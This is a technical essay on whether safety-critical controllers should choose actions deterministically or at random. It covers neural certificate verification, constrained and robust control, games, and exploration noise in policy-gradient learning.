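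Some of this computation would remain without the noise. The software also has to split a deterministic network's groups near the boundary between two actions, because it can't determine which action the network will take there. Away from the boundary, however, each group has only one successor per step. With a softmax over two actions, every group has up to two, which allows up to 128 action sequences over seven steps.

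Bacci and Parker did not run their method on deterministic versions of the same networks, so their results don't show how much time determinism would save. The cruise control task comes from an earlier paper that both co-authored. That paper used the same kinds of shapes to check safety over unlimited time in a setting without probabilities, which suggests that the saving may be large.

### A function that falls on average

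Supermartingale certificates don't require the software to follow branches for a fixed number of steps. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use them to prove that a system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one, with probability at least p. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets four conditions:

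- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target region, the expected value of V falls by at least some fixed amount ε at each step, as long as V is no higher than 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, V has to climb from at most 1 to at least 100 before anything goes wrong. A gambler who starts with one coin in a game that is fair or worse has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding 100 coins, because otherwise the gambler would hold more than one coin on average. By the same argument, V has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. The steady fall by ε rules out runs that continue forever without reaching either the target or 100, so at least 99 per cent of runs reach the target.

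Žikelić and colleagues apply this to a deterministic controller u = π(x) in an environment with a random disturbance ω. The fourth condition then reads:

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε

Here the average is over ω alone. If the controller draws its action at random, the average has to cover the action as well.

This extra average makes the check harder. Both V and the controller are neural networks, so the software can't compute the average exactly. Instead, it divides the possible disturbances into cells, finds an upper bound on V in each cell and adds up the bounds, weighted by each cell's probability. It does this at every point of a grid over the state space and leaves a margin for the states in between. With ten cells per dimension, a disturbance with two components needs 100 cells at each grid point. Independent noise in one action component raises this to 1,000, and noise in two components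 to 10,000. For a BNN controller with 65 random weights, like the smallest fully random controllers Lechner and colleagues certified, the same method would need 10⁶⁵ cells for the weights alone.

Random actions may also add no work to the verification. If the wind w(t) and the action noise e(t) push the state in the same direction, as in x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) + e(t), their sum is a single random number and needs no extra dimension. With a handful of discrete actions, the software only has to compute the average over disturbances once for each action.

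A certificate for a stochastic controller also covers some deterministic controller. At each state, the expected next value of V is an average over the stochastic controller's possible actions, so at least one of them does no worse than the average. A deterministic controller that always picks such an action satisfies the same four conditions with the same V and p, though it may switch abruptly between actions. Randomness therefore can't raise the probability that this kind of certificate can prove. The average action also qualifies if the expected next value of V is convex in the action, meaning that its value at an average of two actions is never higher than the average of its values at those actions, with the same weights. Without convexity, the average action may not qualify, as the earlier example with the post shows.

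### How far deterministic controllers have come

Žikelić and colleagues trained the controller together with the certificate and certified probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. When they started from a briefly trained controller and kept it fixed, they failed to find a certificate in any of the three tasks. Training that controller together with the certificate led to a proof in two of them.

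Guaranteeing a higher probability requires a steeper certificate V, which in turn requires a finer grid. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. The paper also computes tighter limits on how quickly the networks can change between grid points. With both changes, the method certified a probability of 99.9999 per cent on four tasks with two state variables, in less than three minutes each on average.

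The number of state variables is the main limit on the improved method. It reached 99.9999 per cent on one of the two tasks with three variables and 99.99 per cent on the other. In a preliminary test with four variables, the method certified up to 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

Badings and colleagues define the policy as deterministic and memoryless. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) also uses a fixed function of the state and confines the noise to the environment. It links several certified controllers to carry out a longer task, which makes small differences in probability matter. Five stages in a row, each certified at 93 per cent, together guarantee only about 70 per cent, so the paper also proves a tighter bound for each stage. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification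 and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) likewise describes the controllers in work on neural certificates more generally as state-feedback functions.

An engineer could still use these methods for a controller whose continuous action is μ(x) + ε, by treating μ as the controller and the noise ε as part of the disturbance. If the spread of the noise depends on the state, the network can output both the mean and the spread, and the environment model can combine them with a random number drawn from a fixed distribution. However, the methods accept only certain kinds of noise. Badings and colleagues require it to be bounded, so the engineer would first have to truncate Gaussian action noise.

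### When the environment is already noisy

Defenders of stochastic controllers can reply that wind and sensor errors often rule out a guarantee that holds with certainty. The proof then has to deal with probabilities whatever the controller does, so a little extra noise in the actions may make it only slightly harder. The published certificates support part of this reply, since their methods already average over random disturbances and are limited more by the number of state variables than by the disturbance.

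In Avoidance, each state has about 14 possible successors on average even when the controller always takes its most likely action, so the game itself is random. Adding the controller's randomness leaves the collision probability at 0.84, as predicted in the reply, but the check takes almost 900 times as long.

How much probability the noise costs depends on its size relative to the wind. Take the one-number system again, with every state beyond 1 or below −1 unsafe, but now let the wind supply the Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. The controller adds independent Gaussian noise of its own. In the long run, the chance of being outside the safe interval at a given step is as follows:

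| Standard deviation of the action noise | Chance of being outside | Compared with wind alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 11 in 100,000 | 7 times |
| 0.2 | 220 in 100,000 | about 150 times |

Action noise a tenth as large as the wind makes almost no difference. Noise half as large as the wind increases the total standard deviation by only 12 per cent but makes failure seven times as likely. The tails of a bell curve shrink so fast that a slightly wider curve has far more probability beyond a distant limit.

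The effect grows as failures become rarer. If the safe interval were wide enough that wind alone caused a failure at only one step in a billion, adding action noise half as large as the wind would make failures almost 50 times as likely. The reply is therefore strongest when the required probability is modest and the action noise is small compared with the disturbances, and it is much weaker when the required probability is 99.9999 per cent.

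### What verification tools take a policy to be

The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues shows how thoroughly the field assumes that policies are deterministic. Its formal definitions represent the policy as a fixed function f from inputs to outputs. In the basic check, a policy violates a requirement if some input x in a given set X has an output f(x) in a set Y of unsafe outputs. The definition for recurrent networks adds a hidden state as a second input, and the one for teams of agents gives each agent its own function, but neither includes a random draw.

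The output may be a list of action probabilities, so the definitions don't exclude stochastic policies altogether, but the requirement must then apply to the probabilities. In one example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot faces an obstacle and must never choose "forward". They require the score for "left" or "right" to be higher than the score for "forward". This is enough if the robot always takes the action with the highest score. A robot that samples its actions could satisfy the same requirement with probabilities of 0.4 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.3 for forward, and would drive into the obstacle three times in ten.

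A stricter requirement fixes this without any new verification tool. In a softmax, the probability of "forward" is at most e^(−d), where d is how far some other action's score exceeds that of "forward". If the tool proves that d is at least 6.9 for every input in X, the chance of driving forward is at most about one in a thousand per decision. Over 50 decisions with inputs in X, it is at most 5 per cent. The check needs only one pass over the network and no branches, but the bound grows with every decision, so the method suits short encounters better than unlimited operation.

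The methods that the survey classes as probabilistic mostly address uncertainty from sources other than random actions. For single decisions, they estimate how often an uncertain input, such as a noisy sensor reading, leads to an unsafe action. The survey's comparison of tools includes neither Gross and Spieker's method nor Bacci and Parker's.

More recent work on model checking differs on whether policies can be stochastic. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) defines a policy as a function that returns one action per state, and *Weight-Space Programming* describes COOL-MC as querying the policy for an action in each reachable state. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) allows stochastic policies and builds a chain that combines the randomness of the environment and the policy,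 as Gross and Spieker do.

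## When a random choice is safer in principle

Easier proofs are a weak reason to choose a deterministic controller if the safest controller for the task has to be random. It never has to be random when the model is known and the state is fully observed, so premise 2 holds in that case. A random controller can be safer if either condition fails or if the safety requirement involves more than a single probability.

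### Why an average cannot beat the best action

Suppose the next state is f(x, u, w), where the engineer knows the distribution of the disturbance w, and the system has to stay safe until step N. Let V_k(x) be the probability of staying safe from step k to the end if the controller takes the best action at every step. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. At earlier steps it is 0 for unsafe states, and for safe ones:

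V_k(x) = max over u of E[V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w))]

The proof works backwards from step N. Suppose no controller, random or not, can do better than V_{k+1} from step k+1 onwards. If a controller draws its action at random at step k, its chance of staying safe is then at most a weighted average of the values E[V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w))]. An average can't exceed its largest term, which here is V_k(x), and the controller that always takes the best action attains that value. For example, if braking keeps a car safe with probability 0.99 and swerving with probability 0.90, choosing between them with a fair coin toss keeps it safe with probability 0.945.

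In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) use this recursion to compute what they call a maximally safe policy. In their example, a controller decides which of two rooms to heat so that both temperatures stay in range despite random disturbances. A best action always exists if there are finitely many actions. If there are infinitely many, they show it is enough for the set of actions that reach any given level of safety to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

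They define a policy as deterministic, so their theorem doesn't compare deterministic controllers with random ones. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that even a controller that draws its actions at random and remembers every past state can't be safer than the best deterministic controller that looks only at the current state and the clock. They assume that the set of actions is compact and that transition probabilities change smoothly enough with state and action. Without such conditions there may be no safest action, for instance if safety keeps improving as the throttle approaches a setting it isn't allowed to reach. Even then, choosing at random has no advantage, because some action the random controller might draw is at least as safe as its average.

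*Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) treats the reach-avoid problem, in which the system must also reach a target. The same proof applies if V is 1 in the target and 0 in unsafe states.

Another argument shows more clearly where exceptions can come from. Suppose we write down in advance all the random numbers a stochastic controller will use during a run. As with a fixed seed, the controller is then deterministic if it keeps track of its place in the list. The stochastic controller's chance of staying safe is an average over all possible lists, so with at least one list the deterministic controller is at least as likely to stay safe. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) rely on a general form of this equivalence, in which a stochastic controller with memory can be replaced by a deterministic one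 drawn at random before the run begins.

The argument works only if there is a single number to average, such as the probability of safety under one known model. It fails if the same list has to score well on two measures or under two models, if an opponent can read the list, or if two robots have to use the same list.

### A budget that holds only on average

A delivery robot can take a short route, which passes through an area where people walk for 10 seconds, or a long route, which avoids them. The safety budget allows an average of 5 seconds near people per trip. To meet this budget on a single trip, a deterministic controller has to take the long route. A controller that picks the route by tossing a fair coin also meets the budget and is faster on half its trips, but on those trips it spends 10 seconds near people, twice the average allowed.

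The coin flip improves speed but not safety, because the long route already has an expected cost of 0. By the same averaging argument, some deterministic controller always has the lowest expected cost. If that controller exceeds the budget, every random one does too.

Determinism is harder to defend when there are two budgets. Suppose one route passes people on the east side of the building for 10 seconds, the other passes people on the west side for 10 seconds, and each group may be exposed for only 5 seconds per trip on average. Either route alone exceeds one group's budget, but choosing between them with a fair coin exposes each group for 5 seconds on average, which meets both budgets. The expected-cost guarantee therefore depends on the random choice, at least for a single trip.

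Neither coin helps when the guarantee must hold on every run. If no trip may exceed 5 seconds, the controller can never take a 10-second route. A random controller that always stays within budget does so whichever list of random numbers it uses, so the engineer can keep the list with the highest reward.

Over repeated trips, a deterministic controller can track the budget instead of tossing a coin. If the total budget for ten trips is 50 seconds, the robot with one short route can take it five times and the long route five times. It does as well as the coin on average and never exceeds the budget, whereas about 38 per cent of ten-trip runs with the coin do. Alternating between east and west also meets both groups' budgets over every pair of trips. Even for a single trip, natural variation can replace the coin. If the robot starts equally often from two loading bays, it can take the short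 route from one and the long route from the other.

### One coin toss between two verified controllers

A limit on the probability of failure can create the same trade-off. Schmid and colleagues look for the controller with the lowest expected running cost among those that keep the whole run safe with probability at least α. They add a reward λ for staying in the safe set throughout the run. For any fixed λ, some deterministic controller is optimal, and raising λ makes the optimal controller safer. They then search for the smallest λ at which the optimal controller is safe with probability at least α.

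At that λ, several controllers may tie while differing in cost and success probability. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) builds the best random controller by choosing randomly between the lowest-cost and the safest of them, once, before the run. Suppose the safest has cost 100 and success probability 0.99, the lowest-cost one has cost 20 and success probability 0.90, and the required success probability is 0.95. Choosing the lowest-cost controller with probability 4/9 meets the requirement exactly and lowers the average cost from 100 to about 64.

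This kind of randomness adds little verification work. The engineer proves a failure bound for each controller separately, 1 and 10 per cent in the example, and averages them. Unlike in the models of Gross and Spieker, the engineer doesn't have to follow branches at every step.

The 95 per cent guarantee holds only until the coin is tossed. After that, four runs in nine use a controller with a 10 per cent chance of failure, and a passenger who knew that controller had been chosen would have reason to object. The coin isn't necessary for safety, because the safer of the two controllers always meets the requirement by itself, but using it every time raises the running cost.

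Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal controllers for this problem can be "controversial" because they may recommend actions that are likely to violate safety when every safe action has a high cost. Their formulation also needs one bit of memory to record whether the run has already left the safe set. Once it has, the safety reward is lost, and the optimal controller minimises cost alone for the rest of the run. Both problems come from the objective and would remain if the controller were deterministic.

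### The price of insisting on a deterministic controller

Even where a good deterministic controller exists, it may be hard to find. For an average budget, standard linear programming finds the best stochastic controller efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

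A small example shows why. A robot may come to one of three junctions, each with a shortcut. Using the first shortcut adds 6 to the average cost of a run and 9 to its average reward. The second and third each add 5 to the cost and 7 to the reward. The budget is 10. A stochastic controller can always take the first shortcut, which gives the most reward per unit of cost, and use the rest of the budget to take the second 80 per cent of the time, for a reward of 14.6. A deterministic controller has to use each shortcut always or never. Its best choice is the second and third, for a reward of 14, even though the first gives more reward per unit of cost. With three junctions we can try every combination, but with 50 there are more than 10¹⁵. This is the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly but often has good approximate solutions.

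McMahan shows that approximation also works here, with an algorithm that computes a deterministic controller that stays within the budget and comes as close as desired to the best possible reward. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The algorithm handles limits on average cost as well as the almost-sure and anytime constraints. According to McMahan, the average-cost question had been open for nearly 25 years.

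The algorithm reverses the problem by minimising cost subject to a demand for reward. The controller stores this demand as part of its state. At each step it picks an action and sets a new demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands covers the current one. For example, a demand of 8 can be met by an action that earns 2 and leads with equal probability to two states with demands of 4 and 8. The controller can thus set higher demands in states where reward can be earned at lower cost. Rounding the demands keeps their number manageable and affects the reward but not the budget.

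The result is a deterministic controller with memory, since it may act differently in the same state depending on the demand. McMahan extends the method to random costs and to an unlimited horizon in which later steps count for less. The method doesn't cover more than one of these constraints at a time, or chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad outcome. There are proofs that no efficient approximation is possible in general for those cases. Even finding one deterministic controller that satisfies a single chance constraint, or two of the others, is NP-hard.

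If the bad outcome is entering an unsafe state, however, the recursion for V finds the safest controller efficiently when states and actions are finite. The extra bit that Schmid and colleagues use also turns the probability of leaving the safe set into an ordinary average cost, equal to 1 at the first exit, which McMahan's method can handle. The difficult chance constraints are those on accumulated quantities, such as a limit on the probability of using more than a given amount of fuel. For these, and for several budgets at once, preferring a deterministic controller can require significantly more computation.

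### Two places that look the same

Bacci and Parker give a partly hidden state as one reason to act at random. Suppose a robot has to turn left at a first junction and right at a second, but its camera sees the same picture at both. A wrong turn leads down a stairwell. If the robot has no memory, it must use the same rule at both junctions, so any deterministic rule fails at one of them. If it instead turns left with probability p at each junction, it makes both turns correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 25 per cent.

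The coin therefore raises the probabilistic guarantee from 0 to 25 per cent. It gives no sure guarantee, because turning left twice remains possible.

The list argument applies here because two coin tosses produce four possible lists of turns, and one of them, left-right, always succeeds. A robot can follow that list if it remembers whether it has passed one junction, so one bit of memory helps far more than the coin does.

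Memory is harder to use well in a realistic system. If a sensor is noisy, the best action may depend on every reading so far. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) studies the highest probability of staying safe under such conditions and describes it as quite likely impossible to compute exactly. Its goal is instead a suboptimal controller and a lower bound on that probability. The list argument proves that some deterministic controller with memory is at least as safe as any random one, but an engineer may not be able to find it. If a controller is limited to a few bits of memory, a random choice can still improve safety.

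### A model that may be wrong

All the probabilities so far assume that the engineer knows the model. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider an engineer who has an existing controller, an inaccurate model and a known limit on its errors. They call a new controller safe if it performs at least as well on average as the existing one. This guarantee concerns expected return, which may have nothing to do with unsafe states. They then look for the controller with the largest worst-case improvement over the existing one, across all models within the error limit.

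Their example has two actions and two possible models. The last column gives the improvement over the existing controller under the model where that improvement is smaller.

| Choice | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Worst return | Worst improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action a₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action a₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

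Each action improves on the existing controller under one model and only matches it under the other. Choosing between them by coin flip gains 0.5 on average under both models. Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant bounds the loss from using only deterministic policies. They mean the relative loss: the ratio of the randomized policy's guaranteed improvement to the deterministic policy's is unbounded because the latter is zero. The absolute loss in this example is 0.5.

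The advantage also depends on measuring performance against the existing controller. An engineer who wants the highest worst-case return should always choose a₂, which guarantees 2, whereas the coin guarantees only 1.5. The coin also doesn't guarantee an improvement in every run, since under model 2 half the runs use a₁ and gain nothing.

The average gain from a random choice also depends on when the worst model is picked, which in this kind of analysis is done by an imaginary opponent called nature. If nature has to choose before the coin lands, the average gain is 0.5 whatever it chooses. If it may choose afterwards, it picks model 2 if the action is a₁ and model 1 if it is a₂, and the gain is always zero. The right order depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Road friction doesn't respond to a coin toss inside the car, so for an unknown physical constant it is reasonable to let nature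 move first. The order doesn't affect a sure guarantee, because that has to hold for every combination of action and model.

Choosing at random can improve the guaranteed probability of safety as well as the expected return. Suppose a road is either dry or icy and the car can't tell which. Braking avoids an accident with probability 0.99 on a dry road and 0.60 on ice, while steering does so with probability 0.60 on a dry road and 0.99 on ice. Either action alone guarantees a probability of only 0.60. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 0.795 on either road, provided the road's condition is fixed before the coin lands.

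The gain disappears if each action can have its own worst case, ice for braking and a dry road for steering. The coin's worst case is then the average of the two, 0.60. Models that allow this for every state and action are called rectangular, and for them some deterministic controller attains the best worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues also use a rectangular model, but they subtract the existing controller's return under the same conditions, so the worst case can no longer be found for each action separately. In their example, the existing controller also uses a₁, so a model that makes a₁ bad also lowers the return being subtracted.

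Finding the best controller under their criterion is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst model for a given controller. Their practical algorithm assumes that the model makes no errors about the existing controller's actions, on the grounds that most of the data come from running it. The existing controller's return is then a known constant, and the problem reduces to maximising worst-case return in a rectangular model. Some deterministic controller is optimal for that problem, so the approximation removes the need to randomise.

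If the task repeats under the same unknown model, memory helps more than a coin toss. In the table's example, one trial of a₁ returns either 3 or 1, which reveals the model. The controller can then gain 1 per run by continuing with a₁ or switching to a₂, whichever is better under that model. Two robots can also share the risk without a coin. If one uses a₁ and the other a₂, their average gain is 0.5 under either model. Tossing a coin once to choose between two verified controllers gives the same expected gain, but it is a weaker substitute because an engineer who keeps the chosen controller for years may be keeping the one that gains nothing. The coin is most useful for a decision that a single system makes once and can't learn from, like the choice between braking and steering.

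### Two identical robots

Two robots meet head-on at a passage wide enough for one. They run the same program and see mirror images of the same scene. If the program is deterministic, they always do the same thing, so either both enter and collide or both wait forever. If each robot instead enters with probability p in each round, independently of the other, at least one eventually enters, and the chance that both enter in that same round is p/(2 − p). With p = 0.5, they collide one time in three. With p = 0.01, they collide about 0.5 per cent of the time and wait about 50 rounds on average.

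The random rule guarantees a 99.5 per cent probability that a robot gets through, compared with zero for a deterministic program. But it gives up the certainty of avoiding a collision, which the robots would have if both always waited. If robots that enter together can stop and back out without damage, they can toss coins until one gets through, which happens with probability 1 and no loss of safety.

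An agreed priority rule is better than either. If the robot with the lower serial number goes first, one passes at once and there is no collision. The serial number becomes part of the state, so the two robots no longer observe the same state. This may explain why McMahan lists multi-agent coordination as a strength of deterministic policies, while Bacci and Parker list symmetry breaking as a strength of random ones. McMahan's case applies to robots that can agree on roles beforehand, but robots from different manufacturers may have no common rule and no reliable way to compare numbers.

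Randomness doesn't automatically solve the problem either. If both robots use the same pseudo-random generator with the same seed, they draw the same numbers and stay stuck. They need different seeds, and whoever assigns those could assign different serial numbers instead.

### An opponent who moves at the same moment

*A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, by Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, analyses safety as a game against an opponent. *Discrete time stochastic hybrid dynamical games* computes the highest probability of reaching a target safely against a worst-case opponent. Whether a random controller can do better than a deterministic one depends on what the opponent sees before moving.

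Suppose a drone has to fly past a guard on the left or the right, and the guard catches it by choosing the same side. If the guard sees the drone's choice first, the guard can always catch it. If the drone sees the guard's choice first, it can always get past with a deterministic rule. If both choose at the same moment and the guard knows the drone's program, a drone that chooses deterministically can always be caught. Choosing by a fair coin flip raises its guaranteed probability of getting past from 0 to 50 per cent, but it still can't be sure of getting past because the guard may guess correctly.

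The effect can be much larger over several rounds. In a standard example from the theory of concurrent reachability games, where both sides move at once, a runner hides from an opponent who has a single snowball. Each round, the runner hides or runs and the opponent throws or waits. The runner gets home by running while the opponent waits or after the snowball has been thrown, and loses by running in the same round as the throw. If the runner follows a deterministic program, an opponent who knows it throws in the round the runner leaves, so the runner's guaranteed chance of getting home is zero. If the runner instead picks one of 100 rounds at random, the opponent has at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting, so the guaranteed chance rises to 99 per cent.

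More memory doesn't help a deterministic runner, because an opponent who knows the program and has watched every round can work out what is in the memory. An agreed priority rule doesn't help either when the opponent wants the runner to fail. In the snowball game, one random draw at the start is enough, provided it stays secret. With a coin toss between two verified controllers, the engineer could prove a bound for each one and average the results. That doesn't work here, because each of the 100 deterministic programs has a guaranteed chance of success of zero against an opponent who knows which one is running. The 99 per cent guarantee holds only when the program is drawn at random, so a proof has to include the random choice and an assumption about what the opponent can find out.

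## Exploration: whether learning needs a controller that stays random

A controller that always brakes for obstacles collects no data about swerving, so it cannot learn from its data whether swerving would have been safer. A learner therefore has to vary its actions, and Bacci and Parker claim exploration as one of the benefits of probabilistic policies.

This argument supports variation during learning, but it doesn't show that the variation must be random or continue after learning ends. A learner that chooses once between two actions could try each in turn. If it instead sets a continuous steering angle hundreds of times per run, it can't try every combination, and adding noise is an easy way to get variety.

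A learner can also get variation from the environment. Rozada and colleagues' algorithm uses a deterministic controller from the start and relies on wind and other disturbances to bring it into new situations. This fails if the environment varies too little. According to Montenegro and colleagues, when the model is unknown, the algorithm's worst-case bound on the number of runs grows as 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 260,000.

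### How noise helps a learner

Suppose a controller has one adjustable parameter θ. For each run, the learner draws Gaussian noise e with standard deviation σ, uses θ + e and records the total cost C. Averaged over many runs, the product C·e/σ² equals the slope of the average cost with respect to θ. The learner then moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average cost, and repeats.

Small noise makes this slope hard to estimate. If every run has a cost of about 10, the size of the product is typically about 10/σ, which is 10 for σ = 1 and 100 for σ = 0.1. Noise a tenth as large therefore needs about 100 times as many runs for the same accuracy. But the learner minimises the average cost of the noisy controllers around θ, so with large noise the θ it finds may not be the best one to use without noise.

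### Noise on actions or on parameters

Action noise makes a separate random change at each step, so after a run of 100 steps the learning algorithm has to determine which of 100 changes affected the result. Parameter noise makes only one change per run, but that change has as many components as the controller has parameters.

The two kinds of noise therefore scale differently. For runs of T steps without discounting, Montenegro and colleagues bound the variance of the slope estimate by a multiple of the following quantities:

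| | Action noise | Parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| New noise | At every step | Once per run |
| Controller within a run | Stochastic | Deterministic |
| Variance bound grows with | Action components × T³/σ² | Parameters × T²/σ² |

For a robot with three motors and runs of 100 steps, if the remaining constants are equal, dividing both bounds by T²/σ² gives 3 × 100 = 300 for action noise. For parameter noise, it gives 33 for a linear controller with 33 parameters and 10,000 for a network with 10,000. Parameter noise thus suits small controllers and long runs, while action noise suits large networks. These are upper bounds, so they indicate a tendency but don't determine which method will work better on a given task.

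Parameter noise has an advantage for verification that the variance bounds don't measure. Each run uses a single deterministic controller, so an engineer could draw the parameters, check that controller and start the run only if it passes. Every run would need a new check, so the check would have to be fast, unless all the draws fall within a range of weights that has already been certified. This approach doesn't work for action noise, because the proof has to cover every possible sequence of random changes to the actions.

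### Switching the noise off

Montenegro and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner can train with either kind of noise, switch it off and still come close to the best deterministic controller. Let d be the number of noise components (action components or parameters), σ the standard deviation of the noise in each, and L a measure of how sharply performance responds to a change in them. Switching off the noise changes the expected return by at most Lσ√d. It follows that the controller that performs best with noise is at most 2Lσ√d worse than the best deterministic one once the noise is off. They also construct a case in which the loss is at least 0.28Lσ√d, so no general bound can be more than about seven times smaller.

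The proof assumes that performance changes smoothly and that every local optimum is within some amount β of the best. With the noise σ fixed, the number of runs needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, and the deployed controller falls short of the best deterministic one by at most ε + β + 3Lσ√d on average. To remove the last term, the learner has to reduce σ in proportion to ε. The number of runs then grows as 1/ε⁷, or as 1/ε⁵ under stronger smoothness assumptions. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound on runs by 8 with fixed noise, and by 128 with shrinking noise, or 32 under the stronger assumptions. Montenegro and colleagues present this as showing that convergence is possible and warn against using it to set the noise.

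Their experiments used three simulated robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a running "half cheetah". Each training session had 2,000 rounds of 100 runs, with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between performance with and without noise widened as the variance grew. Yet the best deterministic controllers came from training with a variance of 1 or 10, depending on the task and the method. Parameter noise worked better for the swimmer, which had longer runs and fewer parameters, while action noise worked better for the other two.

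These results support using noise during training and switching it off afterwards. The best controllers were trained with substantial noise, so avoiding randomness throughout would have produced worse deterministic controllers. The 2024 experiments measured only task performance, however, so they are not direct evidence of a safety benefit.

### When the task has a safety budget

The 2025 paper by Montenegro and colleagues adds limits on average costs. Their algorithm gives each cost a penalty weight that rises while the cost exceeds its limit, and it adjusts the controller to reduce the task cost plus the weighted overruns. The C-PGAE version uses action noise, and the C-PGPE version uses parameter noise.

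Switching off the noise changes each cost, like the return, by at most Lσ√d, up or down. If the average cost under noise is below its limit by more than this amount, the noiseless controller also meets the limit, but if the margin is smaller, it may exceed the limit.

The convergence theorem is weaker than the one for problems without limits. Montenegro and colleagues suggest shrinking σ and ω, a second setting that controls how large the penalty weights may become, in proportion to ε. The number of runs then grows as 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁸. But the error bound contains a term proportional to σ/ω, which stays constant when both shrink together, so they state the result up to a constant. Shrinking σ as ε² would make this term shrink too, but would require even more runs.

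They then tested deployment on the swimmer and the hopper, with a cost for the energy used by the motors. They trained linear controllers with noise variances of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, for 3,000 rounds of 100 runs each, and repeated every session five times. For both versions, the safety cost changed more when they switched off the noise if the training noise had been higher. The reward gap also grew with more action noise, but it grew with more parameter noise only where the controller had learned to perform reasonably well. C-PGPE learned more steadily than C-PGAE but performed badly with too much noise. As in 2024, an intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic controller that stayed within the budget.

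The effect of switching off the noise is clearest in the simpler tests. In a two-dimensional linear control task with a cost on the actions, C-PGAE's cost dropped noticeably without the noise, and the deterministic controllers consistently met the limit. In a similar test with a different limit, the deterministic cost stayed below the limit throughout, though with parameter noise the noisy and deterministic cost curves were almost the same. In a robot task where the controller sets velocity and acceleration, the deterministic versions also violated the limit less, especially after training with parameter noise. In a grid world, switching off the noise made almost no difference.

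A simple calculation suggests why the cost tends to fall when the noise is removed. If effort costs u² and the noisy action is u + e, where e has mean zero and variance σ², the average cost is u² + σ². An action of 1 with a noise variance of 0.25 therefore costs 1.25 on average, compared with 1 without noise. The noise also pushes the system off course, and correcting this takes more effort. However, the noise counted toward the cost limit during training, so the learner may have settled on a more cautious controller than the limit required.

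A constraint met under noise can fail without it. For example, the earlier system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(t) has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. Suppose there is a hot spot within 0.05 of zero, and the state may spend at most 20 per cent of steps there on average. With noise, the state is there about 17 per cent of the time, which meets the limit. Without noise, the controller brings the state into the hot spot and leaves it there, which violates the limit. Noise therefore reduces the time spent in a narrow hazard in the middle of the controller's path, although it increases effort penalties, which grow with the size of the action.

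So an engineer has to recheck any average or probabilistic requirement on the noiseless controller that will be deployed, which is easy because that controller can be simulated or verified by itself. A guarantee that holds for every possible noise value needs no second check, as long as zero is one of those values.

### A coin toss between an ambitious policy and a safe one

Training noise in a simulator endangers nobody. If the controller learns on a real machine, however, its actions include that noise for as long as it is learning, and they must still meet the safety requirement. One option is to explore only among actions already proven safe. Another is to choose at random, before each run, between a new policy and one known to be safe.

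*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) uses this second option in an algorithm called S-OPS. The algorithm applies to systems that have finitely many states and actions and initially unknown dynamics. The safety costs vary randomly around fixed averages, while the task losses may change arbitrarily from one run to the next. The learner must know in advance one safe policy and its average cost β, which must be strictly below the limit α.

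Before each run, S-OPS computes an ambitious policy that would meet the limit if every uncertain safety cost were as low as the data allow. It then computes the highest average cost C that the same data allow for this policy. If C exceeds α, the algorithm uses the safe policy with probability

λ = (C − α)/(C − β)

and the ambitious one otherwise. If there are several limits, it uses the largest λ that any of them requires. The table shows how λ changes in an invented example with runs of ten steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, α = 2 and β = 1.

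| Highest plausible cost of the ambitious policy | Chance of using the safe policy | Bound on the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no data yet) | 89% | 2 |
| 4 | 67% | 2 |
| 2.5 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 0% | 2 |

The coin toss thus gradually disappears as the data accumulate. But the ambitious policy may itself choose actions at random, so the learned controller isn't necessarily deterministic.

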